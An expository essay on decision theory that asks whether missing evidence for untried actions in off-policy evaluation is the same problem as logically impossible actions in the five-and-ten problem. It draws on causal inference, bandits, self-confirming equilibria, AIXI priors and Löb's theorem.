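# Untried actions and impossible actions: is missing data the same problem as logical impossibility?

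## Two ways an action can have probability zero

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a shop's recommendation software or a program in a thought experiment. In most of decision theory, the agent should calculate the expected value of each action and take the action with the highest value. Since the agent takes only one action, most of these values are for actions it will not take.

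The standard formulas for an action's expected value divide by the action's probability, so they fail when that probability is zero. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers meet this problem when they try to learn from records in which nobody ever took the action. Researchers who study agents that reason about their own workings meet it when such an agent can prove, from its own program, that it will not take the action. Both cases involve the same division by zero, but it is much less obvious that they have the same underlying problem.

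One simple decision illustrates both cases. An agent may take one of two bills from a table, a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It keeps what it takes and cares only about money.

### A log with no $10 in it

Suppose a log records which bill the agent took and how much money it got in each of 100 such decisions. Every time, the agent took the $5 and got $5. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy that produced a log is called its behaviour policy, or "logging policy" in many papers. Here, the behaviour policy gave probability 1 to taking the $5 and 0 to taking the $10.

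An analyst now wants to know how a different policy, "always take the $10", would have done. This is off-policy evaluation, which *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes as estimating the performance of a counterfactual policy from data logged under another policy. It doesn't require running the new policy, which matters in medicine or education, where testing a bad policy does harm.

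The usual tool is to reweight the log. An entry counts for more if the new policy favours the recorded action more than the old one did, and for less if it favours it less. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the formula for many situations at once; with a single situation it shrinks to

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ)] × rᵢ

where π₀ is the behaviour policy, π the new policy, aᵢ the action in entry i and rᵢ the reward. The fraction in brackets is the importance weight. Had the behaviour policy taken the $10 a fifth of the time, the log would hold about 20 entries for it. Each would get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the estimate would be 20 × 5 × $10 / 100 = $10, which is correct.

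In the all-$5 log, the weight for the $10 is 1/0, but the calculation produces no error because no entry records a $10, so the sum never includes that weight. Each of the hundred entries gets weight 0/1, and the estimate for "always take the $10" is $0. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimator is off by exactly the new policy's expected reward from actions the old policy never took, which here is the full $10. They also prove that unlimited data need not help. In this example, a million more $5 entries would leave the estimate at $0.

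The zero estimate can also be too optimistic. If the analyst records the same decisions as shortfalls from $20, the $5 scores −15 and the $10 scores −10. The estimate for "always take the $10" is still 0, but 0 is now the highest score, so the analyst recommends the $10 with no more evidence than before. Sachdeva and colleagues give a similar example with rewards between −1 and 0. The method can pick a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 because 60 percent of the worse policy's choices are actions missing from the log.

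The positivity condition rules all this out by requiring every action to be evaluated to have a probability above zero in every relevant situation. It is also called "full support" and, in the University of Oxford's *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions*, "overlap". An action is unsupported in a given situation if it never occurs there in the data. Unsupported actions are common because working software is often deterministic. In a toy example from *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), a system always shows three items in the same order to one kind of user, so the other five possible orders have no support.

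Statisticians also distinguish between reasons for an empty cell. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) uses the usual names. A violation of positivity is structural if, for example, a protocol forbids the treatment above a certain age, and random if a small sample happens to contain no male diabetics who had it. The two kinds cannot be told apart from the data alone. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, build a sample in which all 15 people of one type took the action. They show that it is consistent both with a population where such people had to take the action and with one where each had a 1 percent chance of abstaining. They call the second case unlucky, but with those odds all 15 would take the action about 86 percent of the time.

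The same goes for the two bills. A behaviour policy that takes the $10 once in a hundred decisions, on average, still produces an all-$5 log of a hundred decisions more than a third of the time. Collecting more data will fix this if the policy sometimes takes the $10, but not if it never does. Even when more data will help, the early estimates will vary widely. With each $10 entry weighted at 100, a log of a hundred decisions gives an estimate of $0 if it has no such entries, $10 if it has one, and $20 if it has two.

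### What the missing entries take away

The value of the $10 is defined, even though it can't be estimated from the all-$5 log. Statisticians have a notation that distinguishes the value from the estimate.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines one potential outcome per action for each "unit" in a population. Units can be patients, plots of land or, here, the 100 decisions. Y(5) is the money that would result if the agent took the $5 in that decision, and Y(10) is the money that would result if it took the $10. Each decision has both potential outcomes, whichever action the agent takes. A separate assumption, consistency, links them to the data by stating that if the agent in fact took the $5, the recorded outcome is Y(5).

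For any one decision, then, we can never observe both potential outcomes, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Statisticians get around this by using data from other units. If half the entries in a log were for the $10, their average outcome would serve as an estimate of Y(10) for the rest, provided the two halves did not differ systematically in other ways. The all-$5 log has no $10 entries from which to make that estimate.

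Zivich and colleagues show the exact step at which positivity comes in. With a single situation, their derivation is short:

E[Y(10)] = E[Y(10) | A = 10] = E[Y | A = 10]

The left-hand expression is the quantity the analyst wants, the average of Y(10) over all decisions. Defining it requires no assumption about how often the agent took the $10. The first equals sign replaces "all decisions" with "decisions in which the agent took the $10". This step requires that the decisions be comparable and that the agent took the $10 at least once (positivity). The second equals sign follows from consistency. Without positivity, only the left-hand expression is still defined. In the story it equals $10, the value of the bill. The analyst may well know this from experience with money, but cannot learn it from the log.

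Positivity is therefore needed to estimate Y(10) from data, but not to define it. The definition does require, according to Holland, that each unit be "potentially exposable" to each of the causes, whether or not anyone could arrange it in practice. A pupil's schooling qualifies as a cause of a test score because the pupil could have had a different schooling; on Holland's view, the pupil's race or gender does not. The all-$5 log is consistent with this requirement, since the person who took the $5 a hundred times could have taken the $10. The requirement is so mild that applied researchers seldom have reason to think about it, but it becomes doubtful when a program makes the choice.

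### An agent that knows its own program

This time there is no log, and a deterministic computer program chooses the action, so the same input always gives the same output. The program has a copy of its own source code and of the code for its small world, which pays out whatever the program takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent embedded when it is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast this with a person playing a video game, who presses buttons from outside the game and never has to model themselves.

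Suppose the program outputs "5". Given its code, this is a logical truth, like 7 × 8 = 56. A textbook Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every proposition and revises it on evidence. It is also idealised as logically omniscient, meaning that it gives every logical truth probability 1. If the program reasons this way about itself, it assigns P(A = 5) = 1 and P(A = 10) = 0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the general point that in deterministic settings, given an accurate enough description of the world, every action the agent will not take has probability zero.

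The program still has to compare the bills. On one long-standing account, evidential decision theory, the value of an action is the utility the agent expects on the supposition that it takes the action, and probability theory cashes out "on the supposition" by the ratio formula:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For the $10 this gives

E[U | A = 10] = Σ u × P(U = u and A = 10) / P(A = 10) = 0/0

Every numerator is zero, because "I take the $10 and get $10" cannot be more probable than "I take the $10". The difference between this 0/0 and the earlier 1/0 doesn't matter. An analyst who tried to average the rewards of the $10 entries in the log would also divide zero by zero, because there are no such entries.

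The program has the complete rules of its world, including the line of code that pays $10 for taking the $10, and no further observation would add to them. A program that takes the $10 likewise has 0/0 for the $5, but this is harmless because it already has the better bill. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a person who knows she will take the $10 and, when asked to imagine taking the $5, can only think that she would have to be blind, which is an absurd but harmless prediction.

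In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that chooses by proof instead of by probability can take the worse option. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's brief note from a December 2013 workshop, describes such agents and builds on work by Vladimir Slepnev and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. Given a long enough search, however, it proves that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings $0, so it takes the $5.

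The proof is valid. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The program takes the $5, so "I take the $10" is false, and "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true. So are "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". Logic therefore lets the untaken bill have any value, whereas the ratio formula gives it none. The program acts on the first statement because its search found that one. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, explains how the program can find the proof before it has chosen.

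GreaterWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a looser version that needs no formal logic. The agent reasons that if it chooses the $5, the $5 must be more money, because it always chooses whatever is more money, and so it should choose the $5. In another version, which starts from the opposite assumption, an agent convinced that it will never choose the $5 notes that "I choose the $5" is false, infers that choosing it implies any utility, however high, and therefore chooses it. According to the entry, whether a particular algorithm makes either mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself.

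Demski and Garrabrant use the example of choosing between two banknotes because everything in it is known and the right answer is obvious, yet it is still hard to say precisely how the agent should reach that answer. There is no need to fear that machines will be unable to make this choice, and they say outright that this is not their worry.

### Whose zero it is

So far "probability" has meant two different things. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, sorts the uses of the word into families, two of which matter here: a reasoner's degree of belief, and the actual relative frequency of something in a collection. Holland explicitly uses the second, where a probability is only a proportion of units. The zero in the log is a frequency, 0 entries out of 100. If the behaviour policy really does rule out the $10, that frequency results from a zero in the policy's rule. The program's zero is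 a degree of belief, or credence, held by the same agent that is choosing.

An action's frequency can be zero when an analyst's credence in it is not, and the reverse can also happen. The $10 has a frequency of zero in the all-$5 log, but an analyst who has read the log need not be certain about the next decision. If the analyst starts with no opinion on how often the policy takes the $10 and applies Laplace's rule of succession, their credence that the policy will take the $10 next time is 1 in 102.

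For the reverse case, suppose an earlier version of the program took the $10 in half of its decisions and got $10 each time, and the current program has those records in memory. Positivity holds in the records, and every importance weight is finite. But the current program has worked out that it will take the $5. Even with fifty records of taking the $10, its P(A = 10) is 0 and its E[U | A = 10] is 0/0, as before.

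A statistician could fairly reply that which program was running is part of the situation. If we sort the records by program, the current version has no $10 entries and never will, which is a structural violation of positivity like the age limit in the medical protocol. The program's problem then looks like an extreme case of the analyst's. But the word "structural" covers two different things here, because a doctor could break the protocol without contradicting anything, while it would contradict arithmetic for this program to output "10" on this input.

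Philosophers of probability have long known that the ratio formula for conditional probability fails when the condition has probability zero, even though the conditional probability can still have a clear value. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this the zero denominator problem. An infinitely fine dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1 has zero chance of landing on exactly 1/4 or 3/4, but given that it lands on one of them, the chance that it landed on 1/4 is surely one half. Similarly, once we learn that a die has landed odd, "even" has probability zero, but the probability of "even" given "even" should still be 1. Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion, with the ratio formula as a constraint on it wherever the denominator is above zero.

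That repair works well for the analyst. Someone could take the $10 even though the frequency of doing so is zero, so a probability conditional on taking it can exist even though the ratio doesn't define one. It is much less clear that the repair works for the program. Hájek's cases are all things that could happen, and the rule that anything has probability 1 given itself has an exception for the empty proposition, which is true in no possible case. For a reasoner that knows every consequence of its own code, "I take the $10" is such a proposition.

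The analyst can also fit a model, without help from philosophy. If other logs show what people got for taking $1, $2 and $20 bills, a line through those points gives a prediction for the $10. This is extrapolation, which Sachdeva and colleagues treat as one of three standard remedies for unsupported actions. As Zivich and colleagues stress, the analyst has to assume that the truth lies among the possibilities the model allows.

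A program could also fit such a line and use it to predict $10 for taking the $10 bill, without conditioning on its own choice. Does the program, like the analyst, only lack evidence about an untried action, or does its proof that it won't take the $10 leave no fact for the evidence to be about? And if the line gives the right number, has the model removed the five-and-ten problem, or had whoever drew the line already decided what "taking the $10" would mean?

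## The view that both are one problem of missing evidence

The simplest answer is that the program and the analyst both lack any record of what happens when this agent takes the $10. On this view, the harm comes from a low estimate that is never tested. The program's proof is incidental, because an agent can have such an estimate without proving anything about itself.

Demski and Garrabrant supply the best argument for this view, although their interest is in agents that reason about their own code. An agent wrongly predicts that an action will turn out badly, so it doesn't take the action and never gets the feedback that might have corrected the prediction. They call such a prediction a spurious counterfactual when it holds up only because the agent never takes the action. The pattern doesn't require the action to be impossible. Someone who decided at six that she hates olives, and has refused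 them ever since, fits it as well as a program with a proof does.

### What it costs to find out

The pattern appears even in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and sees only the reward from the one it chose.

Suppose the agent chooses in each round between a $5 bill from one stack and a $10 bill from another. It gives probability 0.7 to the second stack being entirely counterfeit, and so worthless, and 0.3 to it being entirely genuine. In fact the stack is genuine.

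To this agent, a bill from the second stack is worth 0.3 × $10 = $3 in expectation. If the agent is myopic, counting only the present round, it takes the $5. It learns nothing about the other stack from this, so in the next round its probability is still 0.3 and it takes the $5 again. It forgoes $5 a round for as long as the game lasts and never sees anything that surprises it.

An agent that also counts later rounds will reason differently. Trying the second stack costs $5 − $3 = $2 in expectation. With probability 0.3 the agent finds that the stack is genuine and gains an extra $5 in every later round, which is worth $1.50 per later round in advance. If the bill turns out to be worthless, the agent goes back to the $5 and loses nothing more. With N rounds in all, the expected gain from trying the second stack at once is

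−2 + 1.5 × (N − 1)

This is −$0.50 for two rounds and +$1 for three, so the trial pays from three rounds on. By the same calculation, an agent that gives probability p to the stack being genuine should try it whenever p is greater than 1/(N + 1). With a hundred rounds to come, a 1 percent chance is enough.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Economists know this pattern from games with several players. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game, each player responds in the best way to correct beliefs about the others, including how they would respond to moves that nobody makes. In *Self-confirming equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine weakened this requirement so that beliefs need only be correct about situations that arise in play. Players see what their opponents do but never what they would have done in other situations, so they can repeat such an equilibrium indefinitely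 without observing anything that contradicts their beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine compare this to the bandit problem.

The later article *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) has an example with nearly the same structure as the two bills. A government chooses high or low redistribution, then a representative citizen decides whether to invest. Under high redistribution, the citizen doesn't invest and the government's payoff is 1.5. The government believes the citizen wouldn't invest under low redistribution either, which would give it a payoff of 1. In fact, the citizen would invest, and the government would get 2. Because the government keeps redistribution high, it never sees the investment that would prove it wrong.

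In a self-confirming equilibrium, the government's model of the economy may include the truth, and its false belief survives because the situations it concerns produce no data. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguish this case from one in which an agent's model leaves out the truth altogether. Such an agent can misread even the data it gets.

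Mistakes in the other direction usually correct themselves. If a government wrongly believes that a new policy will do good, it adopts the policy and sees the bad results. The 2009 article uses this to distinguish self-confirming errors from those the economist Robert Lucas warned about, where a relationship estimated under one policy breaks down once the policy changes. An analyst with a fixed log cannot correct mistakes this way, because they cannot try anything. This is one reason some methods for learning from logs deliberately lower the estimated value of unsupported actions.

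Fudenberg and Levine also simulate a bandit in which a single trial doesn't settle the matter, as it did in the stack example. The familiar option always yields 0, and the new one yields +1 on a success and −1 on a failure. The agent is a Bayesian who initially underestimates the new option's chance of success. The last column below gives the share of time the agent spends on the better option, with earlier periods weighted more heavily.

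| True chance of success | Agent's initial estimate | Value of next period relative to this one | Share of time on the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.9 | 0.506 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.9 | 0.965 |

The impatient agent in the first row never tries the new option. The patient agent in the second row tries it, but returns to the old option for good if the first try fails, which happens 40 percent of the time. In the third row, the new option is better than in the second, but an equally patient agent never tries it because its initial estimate of the option is lower. All three agents reason correctly from their beliefs and data. Patience helps, but it does not guarantee that an agent will find the better option.

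### A prior that forbids exploration

These agents consider only a few possibilities, and a reasoner that considers many more might avoid their problem. The standard model of such a reasoner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is an idealisation that no real computer could run. It starts with a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities, that gives some weight to every computable environment. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less.

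Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can get stuck as well. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and observations. For any computable policy π, however bad, and any ε > 0, there is a prior that still gives weight to every computable environment but makes AIXI follow π for as long as it expects π to bring a reward above ε. They call this a dogmatic prior.

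The proof is short. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments. Build a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation can favour one over the other. The agent's probabilities stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Departing from π yields 0 if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε, so AIXI follows π.

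In the two-bill case, let $10 be a reward of 1 and $5 a reward of 0.5, and let π be "always take the $5". With ε = 0.1, the agent gives a probability of about 91 percent to the hypothesis that taking the $10 even once means getting nothing ever again. It therefore values the $10 at no more than 0.09 and keeps taking the $5. A million rounds of this leave the 91 percent unchanged. Yet the agent has never ruled out the truth, because its mixture has included an environment in which the $10 simply pays $10 from the start.

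AIXI considers every computable possibility, and its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the correct value. Only its estimates for actions it doesn't take can stay wrong, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

The theorem is limited as evidence about real agents because it shows only that some priors have this effect. Someone has to choose the prior with π in mind, and Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also note that the problem doesn't arise in environments where the agent can always get back to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time goes on, because no threat of permanent ruin is credible there. However, the result doesn't depend on AIXI's enormous range of hypotheses. It holds for Bayesian agents generally if one may reweight their priors freely, and *Nonparametric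 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to collections of environments that don't contain their own mixture. In that case, the construction gives each environment a twin that punishes any departure from π and has far more weight.

### Making the agent look

If the problem is missing evidence, making the agent collect some should solve it, and for these agents it largely does. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, instead of averaging over all of them. The agent acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. With the suspect stack of bills, each draw has a 0.3 chance of making the agent try a $10, so the chance that it hasn't tried one after ten draws is below 3 percent.

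They prove that if the true environment is one of a countable set the agent considers, the expected gap between what the agent achieves and the best it could achieve from that point on shrinks to zero, so the prior no longer determines how well the agent does in the long run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives this as a remedy for dogmatic priors. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a stronger remedy, an agent called Inq that explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq eventually has little uncertainty about the result of any course of action, including the ones it decides against.

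Because optimality is judged only "from that point on", an agent that has wandered into a place where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal, since no agent could do better from there. Leike and colleagues can bound the total reward lost along the way only by assuming that the environment is recoverable, roughly that the agent can make up for its mistakes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that, under an assumption about the environment, any agent with a general guarantee of eventual optimality will at some stage be destroyed or incapacitated, because it has to keep trying things and some of them are fatal. Exploring to get missing evidence can therefore do more harm than going without it, but this is a familiar difficulty about learning in a dangerous world and has nothing to do with proofs or self-knowledge.

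### Why people manage

Demski and Garrabrant are puzzled that people have no trouble taking the $10, and suspect that human decision-making does something we don't yet understand. If the problem is missing evidence, the explanation can be more ordinary.

Because the world is regular, someone who prefers simple hypotheses will usually guess well about actions she has never tried. Someone who has spent smaller notes, for example, doesn't need an experiment to know that a $10 bill is worth having. When experiments are necessary, other people have often done them already. Parents tell a child that the stove is hot, and later the child can draw on what the rest of civilisation has tried, so it does most of its own exploring where that is fairly safe.

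This explanation still requires somebody to have touched the first stove. Humanity as a whole also had to explore, without a parent, and it survived largely because, for most of history, one person could hardly do irreparable damage to everyone. Evolution also gives people useful instincts, such as a sense of how solid objects move in space, but it too works by trial, which it could do without ending all life because a new species is unlikely to wipe out all the others. Each explanation depends on a world where most mistakes do no permanent damage, which is close to the recoverability that Leike and colleagues had to assume.

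The account is plausible, and it doesn't assume that people have a special talent for reasoning about impossible actions. It explains how people come to have good estimates for actions they haven't tried, but not how someone already certain of taking the $5 could still use such an estimate.

### The same pattern from different causes

The bandit and the dogmatic prior show that lock-in of this kind requires neither self-knowledge nor logical impossibility. But this doesn't mean that every agent stuck on the $5 is stuck because it lacks evidence. Demski and Garrabrant allow that the pattern can sustain itself either because avoiding an action removes the feedback that would correct a bad prediction, or because avoiding it helps make the prediction true.

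The agent with the suspect stack estimates $3, which is too low whether or not it ever tries a bill, and one trial would show this. In the five-and-ten problem, the program's statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, but only because the program takes the $5. Feedback therefore has no false statement to correct, and it could not supply the payoffs either, because the program already has them from its code.

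The formal results also assume a boundary between agent and environment, treating the outcome as a function of an action that comes from outside the environment. In the redistribution game, the citizen has a definite response to low redistribution, and the government is mistaken about it. Each environment that AIXI considers gives probabilities for what follows any action, including actions AIXI will never take. With this boundary in place, a belief about an untaken action can be wrong, and a trial can correct it. The program lacks this boundary because its action follows from code that is part of the world it reasons about. It therefore cannot simply assume that a function from actions to outcomes exists and that it is only ignorant of that function.

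## The view that an impossible action is a different kind of problem

Almost any further information about $10 bills would help the analyst with the all-$5 log, but the program already has the complete code of its world. According to Demski and Garrabrant, its error is stable, and neither more learning nor more thought will remove it. The program takes the $5 only after a long search for proofs. If it stops early, it finds nothing and takes the $10 by default. More reasoning therefore causes the program's error, and this is the best evidence that its problem differs in kind from the analyst's lack of data.

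### The proof, line by line

The program and its world each take only a few lines of code. A() is the program's output and U() is the money its world pays out.

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

A():  search for proofs of "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
      if one turns up with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The values x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and the arrow is the "if … then" of standard logic. A standard trick called quining lets the program contain a full description of its own code. The program searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do.

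The trouble comes from one sentence of this form, P:

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

The second half looks plainly wrong. But suppose that P had a proof, and that the program's search was long enough to reach it.

1. The program finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since the program returned 5, "A() = 10" is false, which is enough to make the second half of P true.
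4. P is therefore true.

These steps show that if P is provable, then P is true. PA can carry them out itself, because they use only the two pieces of code. They don't yet show that P is provable. For that we need Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

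This is surprising, because one would expect that a system could prove that its proofs are trustworthy without proving or disproving P. The theorem's proof uses a self-referring sentence L, built to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L. It is also provable that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these make P provable.
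2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
3. But that is equivalent to L, so we have now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and P follows by step 2.

So P is provable, the program finds the proof, and it takes the $5. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but the program's search has a limit, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, which Andrew Critch published in 2016.

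Löb's theorem also causes problems outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. A logic of knowledge normally includes the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. By the theorem, an agent that knows this principle for every sentence knows every sentence, including contradictions. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

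Two readers of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a blog version of the same material, asked in the comments whether the same argument would also prove that the program takes the $10. Demski replied that the asymmetry comes from the program's code. The program takes the $5 if it finds a certain proof, and takes the $10 only if it fails to find one. PA cannot in general prove that it has no proof of something, because this would amount to proving its own consistency. If we swapped the two bills in the code, the program would take the $10, but only because it had proved that taking the $5 would bring it nothing.

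Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that treats the bills alike. It accepts any proof of what each action brings, then takes the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it's very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But this depends on the world being simple, as cousin_it (2012) explains in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which programs of this kind model.) Suppose the world's code runs a long calculation before it pays the $10. A proof that the $10 bill pays $10 now has to follow the whole calculation. A spurious proof can skip it by showing only that the program never reaches it, so the program may find the spurious proof first.

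*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a similar derivation and marks the steps where the program needs information about the order in which it will find proofs. The paper then studies an idealised program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. For each action, the program goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen proves that the program's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each action. A program that first checks $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill takes the $5, while one that first checks $10 for the $10 bill takes the $10. Both programs have the same information about the bills and the same goal, so missing evidence can't explain why only the first goes wrong.

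### A prediction that the choice makes true

Suppose an analyst fits a bad line to the records for other bills, predicts that the $10 bill will bring $3, and therefore recommends the $5 bill. The recommendation has no effect on whether the prediction is true. The program, however, proves a statement about the $10 bill and makes its choice because of that proof, and the choice makes the statement true.

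In cousin_it's main example, a program receives an outside proof that a certain action is best, checks that the proof is valid, and then takes that action. A second program can supply a valid proof that makes the first one take the worse option, so checking validity doesn't prevent a bad choice. To mislead the analyst in this way, someone would have to falsify or withhold data.

The choice makes the statement true only in the logician's sense of "if … then". When we ask what would happen if the program took the $10, we usually mean something else, and in that sense "$0" is as wrong as the analyst's $3. Benson-Tilsen similarly notes that the statement's truth doesn't come from any relationship between the world and agents that take the $10. On this reading, the programmer used the wrong kind of conditional. Demski thinks this is an easy mistake to make, and reports that someone had seriously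 proposed an agent much like this one.

The two cases still differ despite this objection. The analyst's line is wrong about Y(10), the potential outcome of taking the $10, and the analyst could find this out by having someone take the bill. We can call the program's statement wrong in the ordinary sense only if we can say what would happen if a program did something its own code rules out.

### Why a little doubt is not enough

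No real program can be certain of its own output, because hardware sometimes fails. This uncertainty puts the probability of taking the $10 slightly above zero, so the ratio formula gives an answer, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this often doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose the program is 95 percent sure that it faces the two-bill decision exactly as described. Within that 95 percent, the spurious proof works as before. If the program averages over the cases, and values the $10 correctly in the remaining 5 percent, its estimate for the $10 is

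0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10 = $0.50

It takes the $5.

The program could instead condition on taking the $10. Its estimate would then depend entirely on the unlikely cases where it does so. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and goes left. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example, in which an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking that action, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

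With the two bills, suppose that a cosmic ray makes the program take the $10 once in a million decisions, and that repairing the damage costs $8. Otherwise, the program takes the $5. Whenever it takes the $10, then, it is damaged, and so

E[U | A = 10] = $10 − $8 = $2

The $2 estimate is less than $5, so an undamaged program takes the $5. Making the damage more common, say once in a hundred decisions, wouldn't help, because the estimate would still be $2. The formula gives a definite value, but it is the value of being a damaged program with a $10 bill.

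A statistician would call the damage a confounder, because it affects both the action and the outcome. The usual remedy is to look at undamaged cases separately. But an undamaged program never takes the $10, so the estimate for those cases is 0/0 again. This could be called an ordinary violation of positivity in the group that matters, but its cause is unusual, because the calculation that requires $10 entries is also the reason the group has none.

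Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the undefined ratio is only part of the problem. Even when the ratio is defined, it can reflect what would cause the agent to take the action, but the agent needs to know what the action would cause.

### Why decision theory might need the impossible

A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if something else were true, usually something false. When the "if" clause is impossible, philosophers call the statement a counterpossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a full theory of good decisions needs counterpossibles.

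They start from causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, which evaluates an action by its causal effects. One way to make this precise is to draw a graph of what causes what, cut the arrows leading into the agent's action, set the action to "take the $10", and follow the effects. This works for the two bills if someone has already drawn a graph with the action as a single node. It's not obvious how to draw such a graph for an agent that is a collection of transistors, or that is spread over several machines.

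Their main argument, however, comes from Newcomblike problems, in which something in the world predicts or copies the agent's choice. For example, suppose two identical deterministic programs play a game once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither choice causes the other, so a causal reasoner treats the other program's probability of cooperating as a fixed number p. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the causal reasoner defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1.

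Since the programs are identical, one can't cooperate while the other defects. A reasoner that takes this into account compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. To make this comparison, it has to suppose that the programs' shared algorithm gives one output, then that it gives the other. The algorithm is deterministic, so at least one of these suppositions is logically impossible.

Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect even against an exact copy, so this example gives them no reason to want counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein reply that such problems don't require perfect copies. An AI system could face one with its own programmers if they could predict its choice with 90 percent accuracy. The argument still depends on a copy or a predictor. It is weaker in the example with only the two bills, where changing the program's physical output would be enough to get the right answer.

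### Two attempts at a formal method

The first of Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts adds a node for the algorithm itself to the causal graph, alongside the nodes for events. This node has arrows to every place where the algorithm runs. To evaluate an action, we set the node to that action and follow the effects. In the game above, this correctly changes both programs' choices together.

The graph is hard to draw because someone has to recognise that two physical systems run the same algorithm, even if one version is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Recognising exact copies isn't enough, because an opponent might copy the agent's choice 80 percent of the time and do the opposite otherwise, or base its choice on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for how changing one logical fact should affect others.

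Their second attempt searches for proofs instead of using a graph. The procedure lists the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and checks whether PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows". It returns the first action with such a proof. In the game, it finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to locate the copies, because the proof identifies them.

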